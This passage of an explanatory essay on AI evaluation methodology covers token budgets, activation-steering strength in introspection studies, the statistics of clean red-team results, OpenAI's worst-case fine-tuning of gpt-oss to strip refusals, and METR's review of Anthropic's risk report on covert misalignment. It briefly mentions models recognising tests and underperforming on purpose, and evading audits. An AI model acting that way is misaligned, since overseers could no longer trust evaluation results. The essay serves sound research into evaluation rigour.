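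Cost is the main limit on dose, though a single run is cheap. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. At that average, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model, and the total grows with the number of models, tasks and settings.

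### What a larger token budget adds

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues measured how much the budget matters. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) and added AISI's earlier results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks. The models dated from April 2025 to April 2026.

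On the five main benchmarks, each run could use 5 to 30 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues describe this as 10 to 1,000 times the usual defaults, although the most generous published budgets for software tasks were close to this size. When a model's working text grew too long, the model summarised it and carried on. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run ended if it gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. Each model had five runs per task in which it was told whether each answer was right, and five in which it was told only that the answer had been saved.

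The table compares the upper end of the usual budgets with the largest budget tested. The last column gives each gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
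| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench both gained 0.3 points, but the HealthBench budget rose more than 600-fold while the SWE-Bench Pro budget less than doubled. TerminalBench gained only 1.3 points, but its budget rose by only about a third, so its curve was rising nearly as steeply as FrontierMath's. We can learn little about the rest of the curve from two budgets that close together, as with the narrow dose ranges in many drug trials. The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam were large but varied widely between models.

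A curve that has stopped rising is better evidence that more tokens wouldn't help. McFadyen and colleagues measured how fast each score was still rising at the largest budget:

growth = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀(2)

They counted growth below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase as a plateau. Since log₁₀(2) is about 0.3, the cutoff is a rise of about 0.3 points over the last doubling. A model that went from 60.0% to 60.2% over that doubling has reached a plateau (0.7 points per tenfold increase), but one that went from 60% to 61% has not (3.3 points per tenfold increase).

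By this rule, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on AISI's short cyber tasks at 50 million. All six levelled off on HealthBench within the usual 16,000 tokens. Results on the other benchmarks were mixed.

One or two runs can decide whether a curve counts as a plateau. Each SWE-Bench Pro curve comes from 500 runs, so it still counts as a plateau if one run succeeds during the last doubling, but not if two do. Each FrontierMath curve comes from only 60 runs, so one late success is enough to stop it counting as a plateau. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 was still improving without feedback but not with it, and Claude Opus 4.6 showed the reverse, which may well be chance.

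A model may also use much less than its token budget, just as most patients in NECTAR-HF never received the intended current. Without feedback, every HealthBench run and 94% of FrontierMath runs ended because the model kept repeating its answer, not because it ran out of tokens. The flat HealthBench curve is therefore good evidence that these models soon stop finding new answers on their own, but weaker evidence about what 10 million tokens of useful work could achieve.

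#### Feedback, scoring and separate attempts

The scoring was generous, because a model got credit if any of its answers was right, even if it later replaced it with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench.

Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where the larger budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without it. A model that writes software can often run it to see whether it works, so feedback is realistic for coding tasks. Someone who asks a model an expert question usually has no answer key, so the 8.3-point gain is the better guide for that use.

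The study also used the same simple scaffold for every model. A scaffold is the software that runs a model in a loop and connects it to its tools, and one built for a particular benchmark might have raised scores. The FrontierMath results are the least certain, because there were only 12 tasks and newer models may have seen some of them in training.

How testers divide the tokens also matters. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. With the ten shorter runs, the share of tasks solved rose from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench, but by only about 3 percentage points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. On HealthBench, success meant scoring above the overall median.

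Extra effort on HealthBench therefore seemed to help very little when it went into a single run, but a lot when it went into fresh attempts. A single number can't describe the dose here, just as it can't in vagus nerve stimulation, where both current and pulse rate matter.

### Longer tasks need larger budgets

AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares how long a task takes a skilled person with the fewest tokens that any model needed to solve it. A model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. The relation varies considerably from task to task, and AISI has tested it only on cybersecurity and software. But if it holds, a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and a model that has run out of tokens looks like one that can manage only short tasks.

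AISI's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. For the leading models on AISI's short cyber tasks, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to about 14.

The budget also changed how fast AI seemed to be improving. Among models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. Using the smaller budget, AISI had earlier estimated that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. A trend 60% steeper would double them about every 2.9 months.

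AISI therefore recommends reporting a capability curve of performance against budget instead of a single score. It is also trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by looking for the point where a larger budget no longer lets a model solve harder tasks. A failure below that budget would be weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, and a failure above it would be much stronger evidence.

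But a curve of success against token budget can be flat because the budgets are ample or because they are far too small. AISI's simulated attack on a company network, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who tried budgets of 5, 10 and 20 million tokens would have seen no completions and might have concluded that the curve had levelled off.

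Partial credit can show whether a model failed because its token budget was too small. The Last Ones has 32 steps, and a model that completes more of them as the budget grows has not reached its limit. Evaluators can also estimate the necessary budget before any run from the time the task takes a human. A 20-hour task will probably need tens of millions of tokens.

Irregular, the AI security company that partnered with AISI on the earlier cyber study, proposed another way to choose a budget, using the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high when the budget is too small for the model to finish, falls as successes appear, and rises again when extra tokens go to runs that can no longer succeed. AISI suggests looking for the budget where the cost per success is lowest.

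The budget with the lowest cost per success suits someone estimating what an attack would cost, but it may be too small to make a null result informative. Suppose a run costs $2 and succeeds 10% of the time at one budget, and costs $10 and succeeds 30% of the time at a larger one. The cost per success is $20 at the smaller budget and about $33 at the larger one. A tester who picked the smaller budget for its lower cost per success would miss two-thirds of the successes expected from the same number of runs at the larger budget.

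### How old defaults work against new models

Testers often inherit a token budget from earlier evaluations, much as depression researchers inherited 2 milliamps. In cybersecurity, the inherited budgets were once roughly adequate, because older models lost track of their work and failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens were mostly wasted. From November 2025, however, AISI and Irregular found that new models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

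The same default token budget can therefore be nearly adequate for an old model and far too small for a new one. One recent model's time horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours at 50 million. AISI found that newer models generally gained more from extra tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while later ones generally kept improving. At a small budget, a newer model may seem no better than its predecessor only because both ran out of tokens.

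Other settings can favour the newer model. McFadyen and colleagues found that older models gained more from ten separate runs on all five main benchmarks, because newer models made better use of a single long run. A tester who allows only one run may underestimate what the older model can do. Giving both models the same settings does not remove this bias, so it is safer to compare them over a wide range of token budgets and with more than one way of dividing the tokens between runs.

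Readers of published results often can't tell whether this problem arose. Of 61 sources that reported results on the five main benchmarks, 42 did not report a token budget and 57 did not report a limit on the number of turns.

### Outdated models and missing settings

Academic papers often test models that were already behind the best available. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers on how well language models perform in medicine, law, education, coding and other fields, using a language model to extract each paper's details, mostly from abstracts. It scored each paper's best model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and sets GPT-5 at 150, and compared that score with the score of the best model available at the time of testing.

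The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. In 185 of 3,868 papers from 2026, the main model was GPT-3.5 or older. However, many of these papers identified the model only as "ChatGPT", so its version was assumed in the audit.

The 10.45 figure depends heavily on a guess about when testing took place. Only 18% of the full texts gave the date, so for most papers Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap was 14.84 points if they assumed no delay and 3.83 if they assumed a year. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, it was 3.52. That figure could be too low for the field as a whole, because researchers who report the date may also choose their models more carefully, but it is the only one that does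 not depend on an assumed delay.

Many papers also did not report settings that affect the result. Some models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through a problem before answering. Among papers that tested such models, 2.2% of abstracts and 21.2% of full texts reported whether reasoning mode was on. Yet an estimated 52.5% of all abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general. In the terms used earlier for drugs, one model's failure at one setting is evidence against a regimen claim, but a headline such as "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" rejects something closer to a mechanism claim.

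Several small shortfalls can add up to a large one. If nine settings each preserved 90% of a model's performance, and their effects were independent, only 39% would remain. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with nine downgrades that take a coding score from 80.8% to 9.9%. However, only three of the nine steps are based on direct measurements, and each of those also switches to an older model. The example does not measure how much performance any actual paper lost.

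The audit also does not show that the papers' conclusions were wrong, because Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests. They had predicted that papers with negative conclusions would use models that were further behind than those in papers with positive conclusions. The estimated difference was 0.29 points in the opposite direction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.79 points in the opposite direction to 0.20 points in the predicted direction. This null result is precise enough to rule out all but a tiny extra lag in the papers with negative conclusions.

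The negative conclusions are still more likely to be out of date, because a newer model would probably pass a test that an old model passed, but an old model's failure is only weak evidence that a newer one would fail.

### The strength of a change inside the model

In some experiments, researchers add something to a model in measured amounts, so the word "dose" is close to literal. Anthropic did this in 2025 to test whether its models could report on their own internal activity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the method, called concept injection.

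The experimenter asks the model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and records its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) just before it answers. Subtracting the average activations for other words leaves a vector, a list of numbers that represents bread. The experimenter then multiplies this vector by a chosen strength and adds it to one layer's activations while asking the model whether it detects an injected thought.

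At low strengths, the model usually reported nothing unusual, while at high strengths the concept took over its replies. After an injection of "dust", for example, it claimed to see a speck of dust, and at still higher strengths it often wrote garbled text. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best, but even at those strengths and the most effective layer, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in only about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it made no false claims.

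The success rate therefore rises and then falls as strength increases, just as the hypothetical drug worked at 40 mg but not at 160 mg. A null result at one strength could mean that the strength was too low or too high. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reports that researchers usually choose the strength by ad hoc tuning.

Researchers can check for an excessive dose by looking for signs that don't depend on the result they hope for. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) tracked the share of replies that software could still read. Between low strength and the extreme setting, that share fell from 100% to 72% in tests involving gratitude and from 97% to 77% in tests involving a lack of control.

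#### Replications in other models

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts in two large open-weight models. They tested Qwen3-235B at 15 layers and five strengths, in 61,575 trials. Averaged over strengths, its detection rate ranged from 3.6% at one layer to 53.9% at another, so testing only the worst layer would have suggested that Qwen hardly ever detects an injection. Llama 3.1 405B needed strengths of 7 to 10, compared with 3.5 to 6 for Qwen. Neither model was good at naming the concept, with a best rate of about 14% at any layer, and three-quarters of Qwen's specific wrong guesses were "apple".

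These detection rates leave out garbled and off-topic replies, which become more common as the strength rises. At high strengths, the rates may therefore be based on a small and unusual set of replies, much as an analysis of patients who reached the full dose of aducanumab includes only those who could tolerate it. Lederman and Mahowald also kept only strengths at which peak detection was at least 25%. That is a reasonable way to show that an ability exists at some setting, but it makes the average rate look higher than it would at a strength chosen in advance.

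Strong injections can also make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. At one of the settings where Qwen performed well, it claimed in 29% of replies to feel as though it had hands. Its detection rate was higher than 29%, so this bias does not explain the whole effect. A control without any injection would not have revealed the bias.

The layer can matter as much as the strength. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered one of nine sentences inside the model OLMo 3 32B and asked the model which one they had altered. At the same strength, it was right 89.6% of the time when they made the change at the first layer and 37.7% at the seventh. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tried seven layers and five strengths in models that process both images and text, and again found that only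 a narrow range worked.

An injection of adequate strength may still produce a null result if the elicitation is weak. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), injections had a negligible effect on a model's answers by default. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might detect injections, the model identified 39.9% of them and falsely reported one in 0.8% of trials with no injection.

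*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports an even larger effect in Gemma 3 27B. The researchers suspected that training the model to refuse some requests had also taught it to deny having thoughts. When they removed the internal pattern behind refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They made this comparison at strength 2 because the altered model became incoherent at higher strengths, though strength 4 had worked best in the original model. The right dose can change when testers improve the elicitation.

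#### A null result with a dose ladder

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found no sign that eight smaller models, with up to 15 billion parameters, could detect changes to their own internal activity. Ferrara altered that activity in several ways, asked the models whether anything had changed, and compared their answers with those from sham runs in which nothing had. In two of the models, Ferrara also varied the strength of the alteration over a planned range, or dose ladder. The models' answers would have picked out the altered run from a pair of one altered and one sham run 50.07% of the time, where 50% is chance. The analysis ruled out an advantage over chance of more than 0.15 percentage points.

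This null result is more informative than most. A simple classifier trained on the two models' activations could tell altered runs from sham runs with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, the equivalent of target engagement. As a positive control, Ferrara trained one model to report such changes, and that model then classified all 200 test runs correctly.

The combined estimate is less precise than it looks, because one of the two models on the dose ladder gave the same answer every time. This fixes its score at exactly 50% and narrows the combined estimate. The model's stated confidence did vary, and would have identified the altered run 64.7% of the time, so some information about the change reached its output.

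The positive control shows that Ferrara's method could record a correct report, but not that the prompt was good enough to get one from an untrained model. Ferrara required answers in a fixed data format, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that a rigid answer format suppressed detection in Gemma, though not in the larger Qwen model. An experimenter could find out whether these models lack the ability or the elicitation was too weak by repeating the dose ladder with free-form answers and a prompt that explains how detection might work.

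## What does a clean safety evaluation of an AI model show?

Before an AI company releases a model, it usually tests whether the model will produce harmful output, such as help with building a weapon. The testers may run a benchmark of harmful requests or use red teaming, in which people or other AI systems try to get past the model's safeguards. If they find nothing, the company has the null result it wanted. That result may mean that the model is acceptably safe, or that the test was too weak to expose the danger.

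Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far such a clean result should change our minds. The calculation needs two rates. q1 is the probability that one trial finds harm if the model is unsafe, and q0 is the probability that it finds harm if the model is acceptable. q0 is usually above zero, because even an acceptable model may occasionally say something harmful. If n independent trials all find nothing, the likelihood ratio is

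LR = [(1 − q1) / (1 − q0)]^n

We multiply the prior odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio. For a single trial, the formula matches the one for drugs, with q0 replacing the false-positive rate and q1 replacing the overall chance that a working drug gives a positive result.

### The same clean result at different harm rates

AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, contains 520 harmful requests. Suppose that an unsafe model gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of such requests and an acceptable model to 0.05%. The unsafe model is then (0.999/0.9995)^520, or 0.77, times as likely as the acceptable one to give no harmful answers. If we thought there was a 30% chance that the model was unsafe, a clean run should lower our estimate only to 25%, because an unsafe model had a 59% chance of passing all 520 requests.

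If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.073, so the odds fall about fourteenfold and the 30% becomes 3%. An unsafe model would now pass about once in 190 runs and an acceptable one only 7% of the time, so testers should usually expect a few harmful answers even from an acceptable model.

The table shows how many independent prompts, all with clean results, are needed to lower the odds by a given factor. These numbers apply when an acceptable model has half the harm rate of an unsafe one.

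| Harm rate of an unsafe model | Odds fall by half | Odds fall tenfold | Odds fall a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

How far the odds that a model is unsafe need to fall depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds, the odds must fall a hundredfold. With 100,000 prompts, which Kaur takes as a practical limit, a clean benchmark result can't even halve the odds if the harm occurs in fewer than about one answer in 70,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger is that rare, since nobody has good measurements.

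All the rates in these examples are illustrative, and the shift in the odds depends on q0 as well as q1. If an acceptable model has a harm rate of 0.01% instead of 0.5%, the clean run that lowered the odds fourteenfold would lower them about 177-fold. A company that reports a large shift in the odds should therefore state which two kinds of model it is comparing.

How much one failure counts against a model also depends on the rates, though people often assume that it outweighs any number of passes. If an unsafe model gives harmful answers 0.1% of the time and a safe one 0.05%, one harmful answer in 520 raises the odds that the model is unsafe by about half. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, it lowers them almost sevenfold, because an unsafe model should have given about five harmful answers. Kaur correctly describes the clean run as stronger evidence than the single failure at these higher rates,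 but both results count in the model's favour. One reproducible failure does show that the model can produce a certain harm, while a clean run is almost no evidence either way if that harm is rare.

A company may also want to show that a new model is no worse than the last one. That takes more data than a clean run from a single model provides. Kaur estimates that if one model has a harm rate of 1% and the other 0.5%, testing each on 520 prompts gives only a 23% chance of detecting the difference. About 3,700 prompts per model would give an 80% chance. A finding of "no significant difference" on a benchmark of ordinary size is therefore weak evidence that two models are equally safe.

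### What 520 clean answers rule out

If a model passes 520 independent prompts, testers can say with 95% confidence that its true harm rate is at most 0.57%, or about one harmful answer in 174, without assuming any rates beforehand. A model with a harm rate of 0.57% would have a 5% chance of passing them all. This bound is not reassuring for a company whose model answers millions of requests a day, but it accurately reflects the test result and requires no extra testing to report.

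The bound applies only to prompts like the ones in the benchmark. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 requests from real users, and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. However, most of those users were not attacking the model, so a benchmark of attacks should look different from their requests. No large public collection of real attacks exists.

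Tests with single prompts may also fail to show how a model behaves as a conversation develops. Anthropic argued this in a November 2026 paper, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model may refuse a request at first and comply after the user has reframed it several times. Adding more single prompts would tighten the 0.57% bound but would not test for this.

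### What one red-team campaign is worth

One attempt by a skilled attacker can provide much more evidence than one benchmark prompt. Suppose a red-team campaign finds harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. A single clean campaign gives a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, so the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. Kaur expresses this as 3.17 bits, where each bit halves the odds. If unsafe models answer 0.1% of benchmark prompts harmfully and acceptable ones 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 clean answers to provide as much evidence.

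If the campaign also finds harm in 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is 0.1/0.15, so a clean result provides only about 0.6 bits of evidence and lowers the odds that the model is unacceptable by a third. The attackers are as skilled as before, but because they succeed against nearly every model, their failure is weak evidence about which kind they faced. Kaur therefore objects to judging red teams by their attack success rate alone.

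Investigators in a drug trial choose their false-positive rate, but testers in a red-team campaign don't choose q0. To measure it, they would need a model they already know to be acceptable, and they are running the evaluation because they lack that knowledge. q0 also depends on the grading, since a strict grader who counts borderline answers as harmful will find more harm in both acceptable and unacceptable models.

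Kaur suggests using an upper limit for q0 when nobody can estimate it, which gives a cautious figure for the strength of the evidence. Even a high limit can leave useful evidence. If q1 is 90%, a clean campaign lowers the odds tenfold when q0 is zero and fivefold when q0 is 50%. The evidence becomes negligible only when q0 is close to q1. Errors in q1 matter more. If q0 is 10%, a clean campaign lowers the odds 90-fold when q1 is 99%, but less than twofold when q1 is 50%.

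### Measuring q1 on a reference model

Testers can't measure q1 on the model they are evaluating, because they don't know whether it is unsafe. They need a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous property. They can estimate q1 by running the full campaign against the reference model several times and calculating the share of campaigns that find the harm. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report this share.

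A few runs give only a rough estimate of q1. If nine out of ten campaigns find the harm, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 99.7%. With q0 at 10%, a clean campaign against the target could then lower the odds by a factor of anywhere from 2 to more than 300. The estimate is still useful, because without a reference model testers couldn't rule out a q1 close to zero.

As with the positive controls in heart-rhythm studies, the reference model must not be too easy to catch. If the developers train it to give dangerous instructions to anyone who asks, every campaign will succeed against it, but that would not show that the red team could find the same knowledge in a model that usually refuses. Harmful behavior should be about as hard to elicit from the reference model as from the unsafe model that the testers are worried about.

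If a model recognises a test and underperforms on purpose, the true q1 is lower than the estimate from the reference model. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, proposes measuring how well models can notice and evade an audit before deciding how much to trust a clean result.

### How many trials were there?

The exponent n in Kaur's formula makes it tempting to count as many trials as possible. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from the same template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by

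1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between answers within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones. In the example with rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean run would then lower the odds about twofold instead of fourteenfold. The correction is only approximate, but a correlation of 0.1 is modest, and it removes most of the evidence.

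Repeated answers to the same prompt raise a similar problem. Kaur cites the 2023 model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports harmful answers to four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five answers to each prompt, so the 1,640 answers were not independent trials. Counted by prompt, the rate is 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3% to 3.1%. The rate per answer is also relevant, because users receive individual answers, but it cannot be calculated from the card, which does not give the total number of harmful answers.

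In red teaming, a trial is a whole campaign, so an expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial. To run a second, someone has to start again with a different operator or random seed and no knowledge of the first attempt. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the formula in their own favour by counting each message as a trial.

Even campaigns by separate teams can share a weakness, and then the formula overstates the evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the teams' method can expose a certain kind of harm. If it can, each campaign finds the harm in 90% of unsafe models. If it can't, each campaign reports harm in 10% of unsafe models, the same rate as in acceptable ones. The average q1 is 50%, so the formula with n = 5 gives about a nineteenfold reduction in the odds that a model is unsafe after five clean campaigns. The actual reduction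 is only about twofold, for the same reason that repeating a drug trial at one doubtful dose adds little. A sixth campaign with a different method would add more evidence than ten more with the same method.

### Attacks that have to succeed

Researchers who study image classifiers faced this problem before language models were widely used. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. To test a defence, researchers attack it under a limit, called the perturbation budget, on how much they may change the picture. If the attack fails, either the defence works or the attack was poor.

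Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise researchers to raise the perturbation budget until the attack must succeed. If each pixel may change by half the range from black to white, an attacker can turn any picture into a plain grey square, and no classifier can do better than guess. If the attack still fails at that budget, it is broken, and its failures at smaller budgets are not evidence that the model is robust. The success rate should also never fall as the budget rises.

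Carlini and colleagues recommend other checks on the attack's strength. Most attacks alter a picture step by step, so researchers should double the number of steps and confirm that the attack does not succeed more often. An attacker who can see inside the classifier should do better than one who sees only its answers. If the better-informed attacker does worse, the defence may be hiding the information that the attack relies on without making the classifier any harder to fool. They also suggest trying a new attack on models deliberately made insecure.

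Raising the perturbation budget exposes a broken attack, but a working attack may still be too weak at the small budget that matters. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a more demanding check. Evaluators modify the defence so that it is certain to be vulnerable, then run their original attack on it. If the attack finds nothing, they have no reason to trust its failure against the real defence. This is a positive control closely matched to the defence being tested, and it would have shown that the attacks in many published evaluations were too weak. Later work repeatedly found that defences which had survived weak attacks failed against attacks designed for them.

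Language models have no obvious equivalent of the grey square, a setting at which any model must produce harm. But testers who can retrain the model can push it much harder than they could with a list of prompts.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and retrain it. A clean test of the released version would have offered little reassurance, since an attacker could remove its safeguards. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues therefore tried to make the model as dangerous as they could, as they describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to train a similar model from scratch.

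They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, until it almost never refused. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser, and another on cybersecurity, with a command line and 264 hacking challenges. The original model had scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. The retrained model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%, so the original zero was no evidence of how much the model knew.

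A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold of concern if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, or if it poses a comparable danger in another field. OpenAI had judged an earlier model, o3, to be below this threshold. On OpenAI's own four biology tests, the retrained gpt-oss was one point better than o3 on one and worse on the other three. On tests run with an outside organisation, SecureBio, the two were about equal. The cybersecurity training made little difference, and no version beat o3. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded that the model did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity.

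#### How firm is the bound?

This was a far stronger test than a benchmark run on the released model. Wallace and colleagues also looked for signs that more effort would raise the scores. Letting several copies of the model vote on biology answers did not. In cybersecurity, none of the extra training and sampling methods they tried added more than four percentage points. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach, so more training on hacking would probably not have helped much.

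The null result is still weaker than RECOVERY's, where the toxicity of hydroxychloroquine set the ceiling. In the OpenAI study, the ceiling was a judgement about what an attacker could do, and Wallace and colleagues give several reasons why it may be too low. Their training data were limited and included no real examples of unknown software flaws. They used simple scaffolds, although other researchers had got better results by dividing the work among several agents. They also did not restore the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training data. gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which was trained without the same reduction in biological data. That suggests that restoring the data would bring no easy gains, but the two models may differ in other ways.

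The number of attempts also matters. Wallace and colleagues estimate from a fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. They think needing so many attempts would deter an attacker who wants to stay hidden on a live system, but that a well-funded group searching public code for flaws could afford them.

The choice of reference model is a less obvious weakness. o3 was known to be below the High threshold, so its scores show how an acceptable model performs. To learn whether a dangerous model would score differently, the researchers also needed one above the threshold. OpenAI was already treating its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology, but the researchers did not include it in the comparison. If it had scored well above o3 on the same tests, a low score for gpt-oss would have been more convincing. Human experts partly fill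 the gap, since they still did better than the retrained model at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

Cybersecurity had no suitable positive control because OpenAI had judged all its released models to be well below High. In five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Those tests can't rank the models, but they suggest that all of them lacked skills a professional would have. Wallace and colleagues expected a professional to solve every network but did not test any professionals.

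The comparison with other open-weight models is more cautious, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those models. They therefore probably underestimated how dangerous the alternatives already were and overestimated how much danger gpt-oss added. The study is good evidence that a well-funded attacker using the methods of 2025 could not easily have pushed gpt-oss far beyond o3. It is weaker evidence that the model will stay below High, because OpenAI can't recall the downloaded copies and attackers will have better methods later.

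### Agreeing with the result but doubting the test

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses many kinds of evidence to assess the danger that its models might cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to do harm unnoticed), and that severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected. Both claims rely partly on tests that did not find the problem. The report lists as a limitation the possibility that covert capabilities are stronger than Anthropic believes.

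METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, and they did not think the report was good enough to rule out misalignment with confidence.

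In Kaur's terms, they doubted that q1 was high. Suppose, for illustration, that an assessment concludes "low risk" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. The likelihood ratio is 0.74, so a 10% chance of high risk falls only to about 8%. Anyone convinced by the conclusion must have other reasons to believe it, as METR did. Those reasons will weaken as models become more capable, and they might no longer hold if Anthropic applied the same methods to a much stronger model and again concluded that the risk was low.

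The review has its own limits. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions. Examples missing from the public version of the report led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They had to judge whether the methods seemed likely to find a problem, since they could not measure this by running the methods on a model known to have one.

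METR had much more access, including extensive non-public data, when it reviewed a different part of the report, on the risks of AI systems that automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but adds that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, the kind of signal a weak evaluation could miss.

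## What should an AI evaluation fix in advance?

Some trials randomly assign people to do a job with or without an AI model, which makes them both clinical trials and AI evaluations. The dose in such a trial depends on the model and on how much and how well people use it.

### Novices in a laboratory

By early 2025, AI models were outscoring most experts on written tests of biology, and many people feared that the models could help someone with no training make a dangerous virus. But a written test can't show whether a novice with a chatbot can do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by the research nonprofit Active Site that tested this directly. For eight weeks, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks with low-risk materials. Of the participants,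 77 could use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The primary outcome was success at all three core tasks, which together served as a proxy for building a virus. Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62).

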